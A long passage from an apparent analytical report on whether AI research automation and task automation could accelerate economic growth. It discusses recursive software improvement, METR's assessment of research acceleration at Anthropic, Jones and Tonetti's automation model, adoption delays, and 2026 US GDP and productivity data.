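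Spending offers another way to estimate the gain. In the paper's model, making AI workers one point more capable is worth about as much as having 15 to 30% more of them. If a developer divides its research budget sensibly, 1% more AI workers raises research effort by 1% times their share of the budget. For one point of capability to raise research effort by 15%, running AI workers would have to take between half and all of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates compute and how much research AI does, which should help with such estimates.

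The gain per point could also fall as agents run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. People needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% of extra speed. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This is a single task on which people had already tried many ideas, so easy improvements may have been unusually scarce.

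AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two necessary steps each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls by 45%, and improving that step alone could never cut it by more than 50%. Other parts have limited room to improve. If code already runs the chips at 50% of their maximum speed, better code can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress meets the condition for a while and then slows until AI can also improve the remaining parts.

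### How progress divides between algorithms and compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Yet Kaplan also describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

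The two statements fit together because training a released model takes only a small part of a developer's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% was used for experiments and for training that did not directly produce a released model. Chinese developers seem to have similar proportions. Anthropic's models could therefore improve without much larger training runs, while the company used a growing stock of chips to find better algorithms. A developer short of compute for experiments could also gain little by shrinking its final runs. Giving up all of them would have increased OpenAI's compute for experiments by only 11%.

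Some algorithms are also useful only in large training runs. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If developers discover a method at one scale and later measure its benefit at a larger one, part of the measured gain comes from the additional compute.

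Another of Davidson's invented examples shows how to correct for this. A developer uses 10^25 operations for its 2025 model and 3 × 10^25 for its 2026 model. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the 2026 algorithms use only 10^25 operations, the 2025 algorithms can match them with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. Using this smaller gain lowers r by about a quarter. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. A correction of a quarter would still matter if r is close to 1, since it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

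Developers might look for different algorithms if their compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies have had little reason to find methods that work best in small training runs, because they expected to have more compute each year. Academic researchers, who have few chips, already work more on such methods. If AI workers did too, the past dependence on scale would be a poor guide to what they could achieve on fixed hardware.

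Estimates of algorithmic progress usually also include gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of each year's public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold rate used to calculate the 15% threshold. However, these training runs used at most 10^19 operations, so the results leave out gains from methods that help only at larger scales.

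If data is the main source of progress, the loop depends on whether AI workers can produce better data. Filtering text more carefully probably gives a one-time gain. Designing practice problems for AI systems is more open-ended, and AI workers may be able to do much of it.

Figures from OpenAI suggest that progress has recently sped up. The company published the error of 13 of its models, before their final stages of training, in predicting text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that this error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs reduce prediction error, as do better algorithms and data, so the acceleration alone does not show that software was responsible.

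### Evidence from inside Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

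Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the labour needed to double total progress at about four to nine times as much at first, and perhaps ten times by now because the easier improvements are gone.

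This calculation assumes that Anthropic did not give its researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had a strong incentive to do so, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. In the formula that Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by 46%, and doubling both inputs raises it by 100%. After allowing for such an increase in research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR's finding does not resolve this point because it concerns training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. The company may still have added chips because of the AI workers, but an acceleration that depends on more chips is not evidence for a software-only loop.

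The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have just adopted the same method on a large scale later, in which case coding agents need not have caused its speedup. METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies, which fits this explanation. METR accepts that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, but credits AI with most of the acceleration since then.

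Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says the removed material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself, since Anthropic's chips and staff were growing throughout.

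### If the loop runs only inside AI research

An AI system can become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The loop requires only narrow capabilities. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, while it may take years to learn whether a business decision or medical treatment was good.

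Broad capabilities accelerate only if enough of the progress in algorithms carries over to them. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises 3-fold in the first year, 9-fold in the second, 27-fold in the third and 81-fold in the fourth, and that a 1% gain in efficiency raises broad capability by 0.1% in the first year. In one case, that 0.1% stays the same in later years. In the other, it halves every year, perhaps because broad skills need data that better algorithms can't supply.

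| Year | Growth of broad capability, constant response | Growth of broad capability, response halving each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 39% | 9% |
| 4 | 55% | 6% |

In the second case, the economy would experience slowing progress while AI research ran faster than ever. Growth could still rise for a time, because more efficient software makes existing AI services cheaper. If these services accounted for 2% of spending and their cost fell by 90%, the saving would be 1.8% of total spending, about as much as one year of ordinary growth. New uses would add to this, but without new abilities the gain would raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. Chip owners could also keep part of the gain while chips were scarce.

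Some fields would change much faster than the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that mathematics, software and computational chemistry could advance very quickly because computers can check much of the work, while fields where success is harder to measure might change little. New materials designed with computational chemistry would still have to be tested in laboratories and made in factories before they affected output.

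A narrow loop would also struggle to fund its own expansion. Developers buy chips with revenue from customers and money from investors who expect such revenue. If better algorithms did not lead to products customers valued more, revenue would not keep up, and any shortage of experimental compute would last longer. Cunningham and colleagues exclude from their 15% calculation the economic loops through which AI pays for more chips and data, partly because they expect these loops to be slower.

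Narrow and broad progress might not stay separate. An AI system that searched only for higher benchmark scores could discover a method that lets models learn new work from a few examples, as people do. Developers could then apply the method to jobs with little training data, and much of the progress that had stayed inside AI research could quickly reach the rest of the economy.

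## Work that still needs people

A computer can carry out nearly every step of software research, from writing an algorithm to testing it. Most other work, including most research, still has steps that only people can do. If those steps are essential, they limit what the economy gains from AI, no matter how many AI workers the world's chips can run. Economists call such steps weak links.

### What free and unlimited work is worth

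The elasticity of substitution (σ) applies to tasks as well as to machines and labour. Suppose σ between tasks is 1/2, and AI makes some of them free and unlimited. If those tasks account for a share s of income today, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

At this value of σ, tasks combine like the stages of a journey. If the flight takes up half of a traveller's time and then becomes instantaneous, the whole trip takes half as long, and the traveller can make twice as many trips. Further improvements to the flight achieve nothing, because the drive to the airport takes as long as before. For other values of σ, the factor is 1 ÷ (1 − s) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ):

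| Share of income from tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

The 2% row is an example from Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones also points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

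The formula also explains why most of the gain comes late. Suppose AI takes over tasks worth 2.5% of today's income every year, so that it has taken over everything after 40 years. With σ at 0.5, output develops as follows:

| Year | Share of tasks that are free | Output (start = 1) | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 25% | 1.3 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 2 | 5.3% |
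| 30 | 75% | 4 | 11% |
| 36 | 90% | 10 | 33% |
| 38 | 95% | 20 | 100% |

AI advances at the same pace throughout, but in year 10 growth would be less than one percentage point faster than at the start.

Under the formula, the people and machines that used to do the automated work stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be the square of the factor in the table. Free software would then add 4% to output, and making half of all work free would quadruple it. An economy would get more of this extra gain if, for example, more of its programmers could become electricians.

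The size of the gain also depends heavily on σ. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a calculation from the essay. If AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half the value of the economy's inputs, GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2, but GDP would double if σ were 0.5.

Most evidence on σ concerns capital and labour, and the estimates run from about 0.3 to 0.7. The figure for tasks should be lower, because those estimates include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. Spending on computers also suggests a low σ. Computers' share of US business income rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although firms now use far more computing power. When σ is below 1, a task that becomes plentiful gets so cheap that its share of income falls, and more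 goes to whatever is still scarce. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Work that still needs people can raise the pay of those whose jobs AI partly automates. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Today there are more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the parts of their job other than reading scans, which have become more valuable. He expects wages to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, possibly including driving for Uber.

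### What automation did for growth from 1950 to 2023

A low σ limits the gain from automating a fixed set of tasks. But the set of automated tasks has been growing for centuries, so the economy's future also depends on how fast machines take over the remaining ones. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure that speed. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in November 2026, after several drafts whose numbers differed somewhat. The estimates of past automation below are from the March draft.

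In the model of Jones and Tonetti, production requires many tasks, and either a machine or a person can do each one. Firms choose whichever is cheaper, so they switch to a machine when its cost falls to that of a person. At that moment they save nothing. If a task costs $100 either way and the machine's cost then falls by 5% a year, the task costs about $60 ten years later. The benefit of automation is that a task moves from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. In the model,

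productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any general gains that come from neither machines nor people. Jones and Tonetti estimate it indirectly. From 1950 to 2023, labour productivity in US private business, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, rose by 2.3% a year. Productivity rises when machines take over tasks because workers can concentrate on the ones that remain. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, this accounts for 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 points, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so nearly all of that growth must have come from machines. Since capital received 35% of income, machines must have improved about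 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

| | Human tasks taken over per year | Machines' lead over people (points per year) | Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail, from 1987 | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
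| Software, from 1987 | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last column comes from a thought experiment in which machines keep improving but never take over another task after the starting year. For private business, 87% of productivity growth disappears, because improving machines that do the same tasks soon adds very little.

The estimates depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks firms automate have, on average, higher labour costs than the other tasks people still do. Automating such a task frees many workers for the remaining tasks. If firms had instead started with tasks that took little labour, fewer workers would have moved, and more of the 2.3% would be attributed to the baseline rather than to machines. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at things people find hard, such as complex calculation, and to struggle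 with things people find easy, such as walking.

The weakest part of the accounting is the speed of automation. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By this measurement, which they call "heroic", the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation was really half as fast as that, the minimum estimate of the machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, which removes most of the case for crediting machines.

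### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti make the pace of automation depend on research, whereas Aghion, Jones and Jones took it as given in their 2019 chapter. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and higher output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and β to 3, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy, and assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year.

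They simulate two futures. In the first, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones calls the second case "Moore's Law everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. These are the results he presented in May 2026:

| | Growth if the past continues | Income compared with trend | Growth under Moore's Law everywhere | Income compared with trend |
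|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 1 | 4.7% | 1 |
| 2030 | – | – | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| 2040 | 2.3% | 1.04 times | 13.0% | 3.2 times |
| 2050 | – | – | – | 23.5 times |
| 2060 | 2.6% | 1.15 times | – | – |
| 2080 | 3.0% | 1.38 times | – | – |

In the March draft, which had slightly slower growth, income in the fast case becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. But the fast case starts with growth at more than twice the actual rate, so its dates are more useful as a count of years from whenever machines start to improve that fast.

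If past trends continue, the long-run outcome depends on whether the last few tasks still need people. If about 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth very slowly approaches 19% a year. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes. In the March draft, these three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so it would be a long time before growth statistics could show which path the economy is on.

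Whether growth explodes in the intermediate case depends on a ratio that works like the loop gain in other growth models:

(0.5% + 1.43 × speed of automation) ÷ 3%

The 1.43 is 1 ÷ (1 − σ) with σ at 0.3, and the 3% is the initial growth of total output. Growth explodes if the ratio is above 1. The ratio is 0.98 at the 1.7% speed for private business and about 2 at the 4% that the simulation uses for computers. It would reach 1 at 1.75%, and no measurement by ChatGPT is precise enough to separate 1.7% from 1.75%. Whether the ratio is above or below 1 makes little difference in the next few decades, because growth changes slowly in either case.

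Jones also takes seriously the possibility that AI will not speed up growth at all. Electricity, antibiotics and computers never lifted US growth above 2% for long, and perhaps the economy needed all of them just to keep growing at that rate. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the Chinese translation of his published essay, he expects something between no speedup and a dramatic acceleration, and thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links. Anthropic approached Jones about a job after the essay had gone into proofs, and he has worked for the company since 30 June 2026.

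### The speed of automation

Critics who expect much faster growth mostly dispute the speed at which machines take over tasks. The model of Jones and Tonetti shows how much depends on it. If capital's share of income stays constant, and people improve by 0.5% a year, income per person grows by roughly

0.5% + 1.43 × speed of automation

The table also shows how long it takes for half of the remaining human tasks to disappear if the speed does not change.

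| Human tasks taken over per year | Time until half are gone | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.9% |
| 4% (close to the computer industry) | 17 years | 6.2% |
| 10% | 7 years | 15% |
| 25% | 3 years | 36% |

(Actual growth since 1950 has been lower than 2.9% because, in the accounting, other influences subtracted about 0.6 points.)

So growth can be very fast despite weak links if machines remove them quickly, as in the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. But growth accelerates towards a singularity only if the speed of automation also keeps rising. At a constant speed of 10%, income grows by about 15% a year indefinitely.

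*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way automation could stay ahead of the bottlenecks, using a model in which machines learn from data. If the returns to data do not diminish too quickly, machines improve as fast at the tasks they are about to take over as at those they already do. The economy then approaches full automation, and all income eventually goes to capital. This result applies to the distant future, with no specific date.

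Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. By the formula above, 30% growth would require machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks each year, 12 times the historical rate. McCluskey thinks robots will be able to do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that σ will matter much less once the weak links are no longer human. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused patient with dementia at night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at any of these tasks that growth depends on.

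McCluskey is right that the historical data would not show a recent change, because Jones and Tonetti's figures for most industries end in 2017, before language models were widely used. But the main evidence for a change is METR's finding that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks, mostly in software. McCluskey asserts that the trend extends to physical work and gives some examples of robots that have become more dexterous. The tasks that people still do are the ones that have proved hardest to automate, so automating a fifth of them in a year would be much harder than automating a fifth of the tasks people did in 1950. σ would still matter if energy or land replaced human labour as the weak link.

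The economist Dominic Coey makes a broader criticism in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Coey observes that a growth economist would have recognised the model's building blocks ten years ago, and doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy. Coey was responding to the January draft, in which Jones and Tonetti put output 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. Jones's May figures are no higher, at 4% and 15%.

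Coey's most important point is that, in the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, companies have a strong reason to aim their research at whichever task is holding back output. As other tasks become cheap, pay for the remaining human work rises, and so does the reward for automating it. This should speed up automation, although high wages have long given inventors the same incentive to automate the work of electricians and nurses, and machines have not replaced those workers.

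He also argues that AI could lower β by changing the idea production function, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti hold β constant at a value from historical data. They also treat all ideas alike, so their model can't represent AI research that mainly improves AI.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment, as a third input beside machines and people. This would change less than it seems to, because a digital worker that does a person's task is already a machine in the model, and adding many of them has the same effect as automating their tasks sooner. They also would not help with physical work such as rewiring a building. Another suggestion is that better machines may help people with the tasks they still do, whereas in the model machines can only replace people. Many people use AI in this way now, so the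 model probably understates the gains during a long period of partial automation. Coey acknowledges that such extensions are far easier to list than to build.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes the opposite view to McCluskey and examines when physical tasks could remain bottlenecks even with unlimited compute. If compute is limited, people can keep a task simply because automating it costs too much, but if compute grows without limit, they keep it only if no amount of compute would be enough to automate it. Few physical tasks obviously meet this much stronger condition. For example, if a robot could do electrical work at ten times an electrician's cost, the electrician would stay employed for now, but there would be no reason to expect that to last.

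### Weak links inside research

The weak-link argument also applies to the production of ideas. In 2025, Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 chapter with Aghion and Charles Jones, developed a model of AI in research and development. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise the model, research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit how much AI can contribute. Benjamin Jones measures each step's importance by its share of costs, as Charles Jones and Tonetti do.

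The table shows how a drug company might divide its research budget. The shares are invented, and σ is 0.5. The last column shows how much higher technology would end up if all research in the economy had these cost shares and β were 3.1.

| Work that becomes free and unlimited | Share of research costs | Research output, including the rows above | Eventual gain in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, programming, analysis and writing | 30% | 1.4 times | 12% |
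| Choosing questions and judging results | 10% | 1.7 times | 18% |
| Laboratory experiments | 25% | 2.9 times | 40% |
| Clinical trials | 35% | no limit | no limit |

If AI takes over only the desk work, the company gets 1.4 times as much research, whether it runs a thousand AI workers or a billion. The idea production function has no such limit, because research effort, L, rises with every extra worker. It therefore describes cheap AI researchers well only if they can do nearly all of the steps, or if people and equipment for the remaining steps become plentiful at the same time.

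The limit differs greatly between fields. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes scenarios by Alex Imas and co-authors in which AI takes over all non-physical research work. Output doubles in some fields and rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. With σ at 0.5, a doubling would mean that physical work makes up half of research costs, and a 15-fold rise would mean about 7%. With β at 3.1, even a 15-fold rise in every field would eventually leave technology only about 2.4 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

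In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives choosing questions as an example of a weak link. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, he writes in the abstract, but people "must still decide what matrix to invert" and which hypothesis to test. Choosing questions may be one of the first research bottlenecks to disappear, since it requires no physical work or equipment. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, agents did no better when they started from human researchers' ideas. But that study covered AI research, where an agent can quickly find out whether an idea is good. In a field where one test takes a year, bad choices waste much more time and agents get little feedback to learn from.

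Laboratory work is physical, and many experiments are hard to speed up because cells take days to grow and mice take weeks. Robots or extra technicians can run more experiments at once, and AI can design better ones, so that fewer fail. If AI workers propose a hundred times as many promising compounds but the laboratory can test only twice as many, the extra proposals mainly help the laboratory choose better compounds to test. That can help a lot when most compounds fail, but the number of successes still can't exceed the number of tests.

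Benjamin Jones expects people to remain necessary for a long time. In KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, he argues from the history of innovation that automation always creates new bottlenecks that only people can solve, and that people can protect well-paid work by moving towards them. But every machine in that history could do only a limited range of tasks, so the history is weaker evidence about a machine that could learn the new bottleneck tasks as quickly as people do.

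### Shortages of people and delays

Faster automation would end a shortage of workers, but some discoveries take time no matter how many workers, human or artificial, are available. Suppose a drug trial has to follow patients for three years to see whether they live longer. If a country doubles its trial staff and finds enough volunteers, it can test twice as many drugs, but each trial still takes three years.

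To tell a shortage from a delay, one can ask what would happen if another thousand competent workers arrived:

| What a discovery waits for | Effect of more workers | What else would shorten the wait |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator with too few reviewers | The queue gets shorter | Simpler applications |
| Patients' long-term results | More trials, but none ends sooner | An early sign that reliably predicts the result |
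| A waiting period set by law | None | A change in the law |
| Rearranging a factory or hospital | Faster, up to a point | New sites designed for the technology |
| Customers' trust | Little | A good safety record, which takes time |

Wages are another clue to whether a delay comes from a shortage of workers or from something like a legal waiting period, which doesn't raise anyone's wages. If reviewers or laboratory technicians become scarce, their wages should rise relative to other people's, as radiologists' have.

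AI workers may still find ways around a delay. If they discovered a blood test that showed within a month whether a cancer drug worked, trials could be much shorter. But researchers would first have to show that the test predicts survival, which requires following patients for years, and regulators would have to accept the test.

A constant delay affects the level of technology in use more than its growth rate. If science advances by 2% a year and every discovery takes ten years to come into use, the technology in use is about 18% behind the latest discoveries. If science advances by 20% a year, the gap grows to 84%, but after the first ten years the technology in use also improves by 20% a year. A delay slows growth more if it is part of a feedback loop. Suppose machines build machines, and their number would grow by 30% a year if new ones started work at once. If each took five years to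 come into use, their number would grow by about 15% a year.

The best-known case of slow adoption is the electric factory. In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) cited the historian Paul David, who called the shift to factories built around the electric dynamo "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was, including the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and could arrange the factory floor around the flow of work. Many waited to do this until their old buildings and equipment had worn out.

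Part of that delay arose because factories were short of engineers and electricians who understood the new system. AI workers could remove a similar shortage quickly by drawing up plans for every firm at once. But they could not make it worthwhile to scrap a factory with twenty good years left, or persuade a hospital's departments to give up control of their records. New firms can avoid much of this by organising their work around AI from the start. Adoption may then depend on how quickly they take customers from older firms. This is slow in industries such as health care, where licences and long contracts protect existing firms.

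Charles Jones gives self-driving cars as a more recent example. A robot car won a US government race across the desert in 2005, and more than twenty years later most cars still have human drivers. Slow adoption explains only part of that delay, because for much of it the cars weren't good enough for ordinary streets. The example is therefore weak evidence of how long firms would take to adopt an AI worker that could already do the job well. Moll and Imas, who also expect long lags, make a forecast for the next 10 to 15 years in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026).

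Slow adoption also makes it harder to tell a level effect from a growth effect. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while it spread, with inventions that affect growth for longer. Its examples include the dynamo, which led to further inventions across the economy, and the microscope, which improved research. If AI spreads over thirty years, its effect could resemble the light bulb's for most of that time, even if AI is also improving research.

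Harm from AI may face fewer of these delays. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits but may speed up the risks, because damage to a single essential link can stop everything that depends on it. Someone who uses AI to hack the financial system doesn't have to run a clinical trial, get a regulator's approval or reorganise a company. The economy could therefore suffer large losses from AI while most of the gains are still decades away.

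## Growth so far and the forecasts

Official statistics for 2026 show an investment boom in AI, but little sign yet that using AI has sped up growth. Forecasts for the next 10 to 15 years range from almost no extra growth to an economy that doubles every year. Some of this range reflects disagreement about how cheaply companies can run AI workers, but much of it comes from other assumptions.

### Growth from building data centres

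The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In November the bureau raised the third-quarter figure to 4.3%, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1% that quarter. The rate also varies widely between quarters, and was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

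Investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6%, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). But GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a developer imported all the computing equipment for the $8.2 billion campus that Van Nieuwerburgh describes, the campus would add only $2.6 billion to US GDP. The economist James Hamilton calls the net contribution of AI investment "more modest" for this reason in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). He attributes most of the improvement over the second quarter to inventories, goods that firms had produced but not yet sold.

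Building data centres adds to growth only while investment in them is rising. If AI investment rises from 2% to 3% of GDP in one year and half of it is spent on imports, it adds half a percentage point to growth that year. If investment then stays at 3%, it adds almost nothing the following year, and if it falls back to 2%, it subtracts half a point. Gains from using AI can last, because firms keep producing more with the same people and machines.

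*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and adjusts for imports. These categories contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, though imports offset much of this contribution in some quarters. The categories include ordinary office computers and software, so they are only a rough measure of AI investment.

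### Growth from using AI

Gains from using AI should appear in labour productivity, or output per hour of work. The table shows how fast it has grown in US businesses outside farming, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a December release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
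| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Latest four quarters | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 4.9% |

Productivity growth in the latest quarter was the fastest since 2020, but it must have averaged only about 1.6% over the three quarters before. The first estimate for the latest quarter, which Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported in November, was more than a percentage point lower than the current one. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but barely faster than its average since 1947.

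Carollo and colleagues, in an assessment they mostly completed in June 2026, conclude that the recent pickup in productivity largely began before generative AI spread. They find that AI has so far had only small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on employment, mainly among workers early in their careers and in a few occupations. They still expect AI's eventual effect on productivity to be large and lasting.

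Soto and colleagues compare industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but it was already growing faster there, so they suggest watching whether the gap widens. Labour's share of business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. In growth models, labour's share falls when machines take over work, but the actual share had already been declining for decades.

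Shallow use is probably the main reason the effect is still so small. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimate that AI could affect 14% of the economy's labour tasks in mid-2026, but that people used it only about 10% of the times they did those tasks. In their model,

gain in productivity ≈ labour's share × tasks affected × share done with AI × saving each time

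Here productivity means total factor productivity, and the saving is in logarithms, so 0.35 corresponds to a cost reduction of about 30%. With labour's share at 0.6, the gain is

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 ≈ 0.3%

This is the total gain since 2024. It is too small to stand out in figures that statisticians can revise by a full percentage point.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up goods and services at the prices people pay, so it can miss the benefit of something that becomes free. Suppose a family pays an accountant $300 for a tax return. The next year, an AI assistant the family already subscribes to does the job at no extra charge. The accountant does other work worth $300, and the family buys it with the money it saved. GDP is unchanged, although the family now has both a tax return and $300 worth of something else. Korinek and colleagues leave this kind of household use out of their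 scenarios because GDP largely excludes it.

Statistics can also miss growth in paid services when prices fall. If a law firm uses AI to review 2,000 contracts at $250 each instead of 1,000 at $500, its output doubles but its revenue stays at $500,000. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer service output from revenue. They will record no growth in this case unless they detect the lower price.

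Only a limited amount of growth can go unmeasured in this way. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so if all existing software became free and dropped out of the figures, the missing value would be a one-time 2% or so of output. New uses could add much more, but for true growth to be 15% while measured growth was 5%, the unmeasured gains would have to grow by about 10% of GDP every year.

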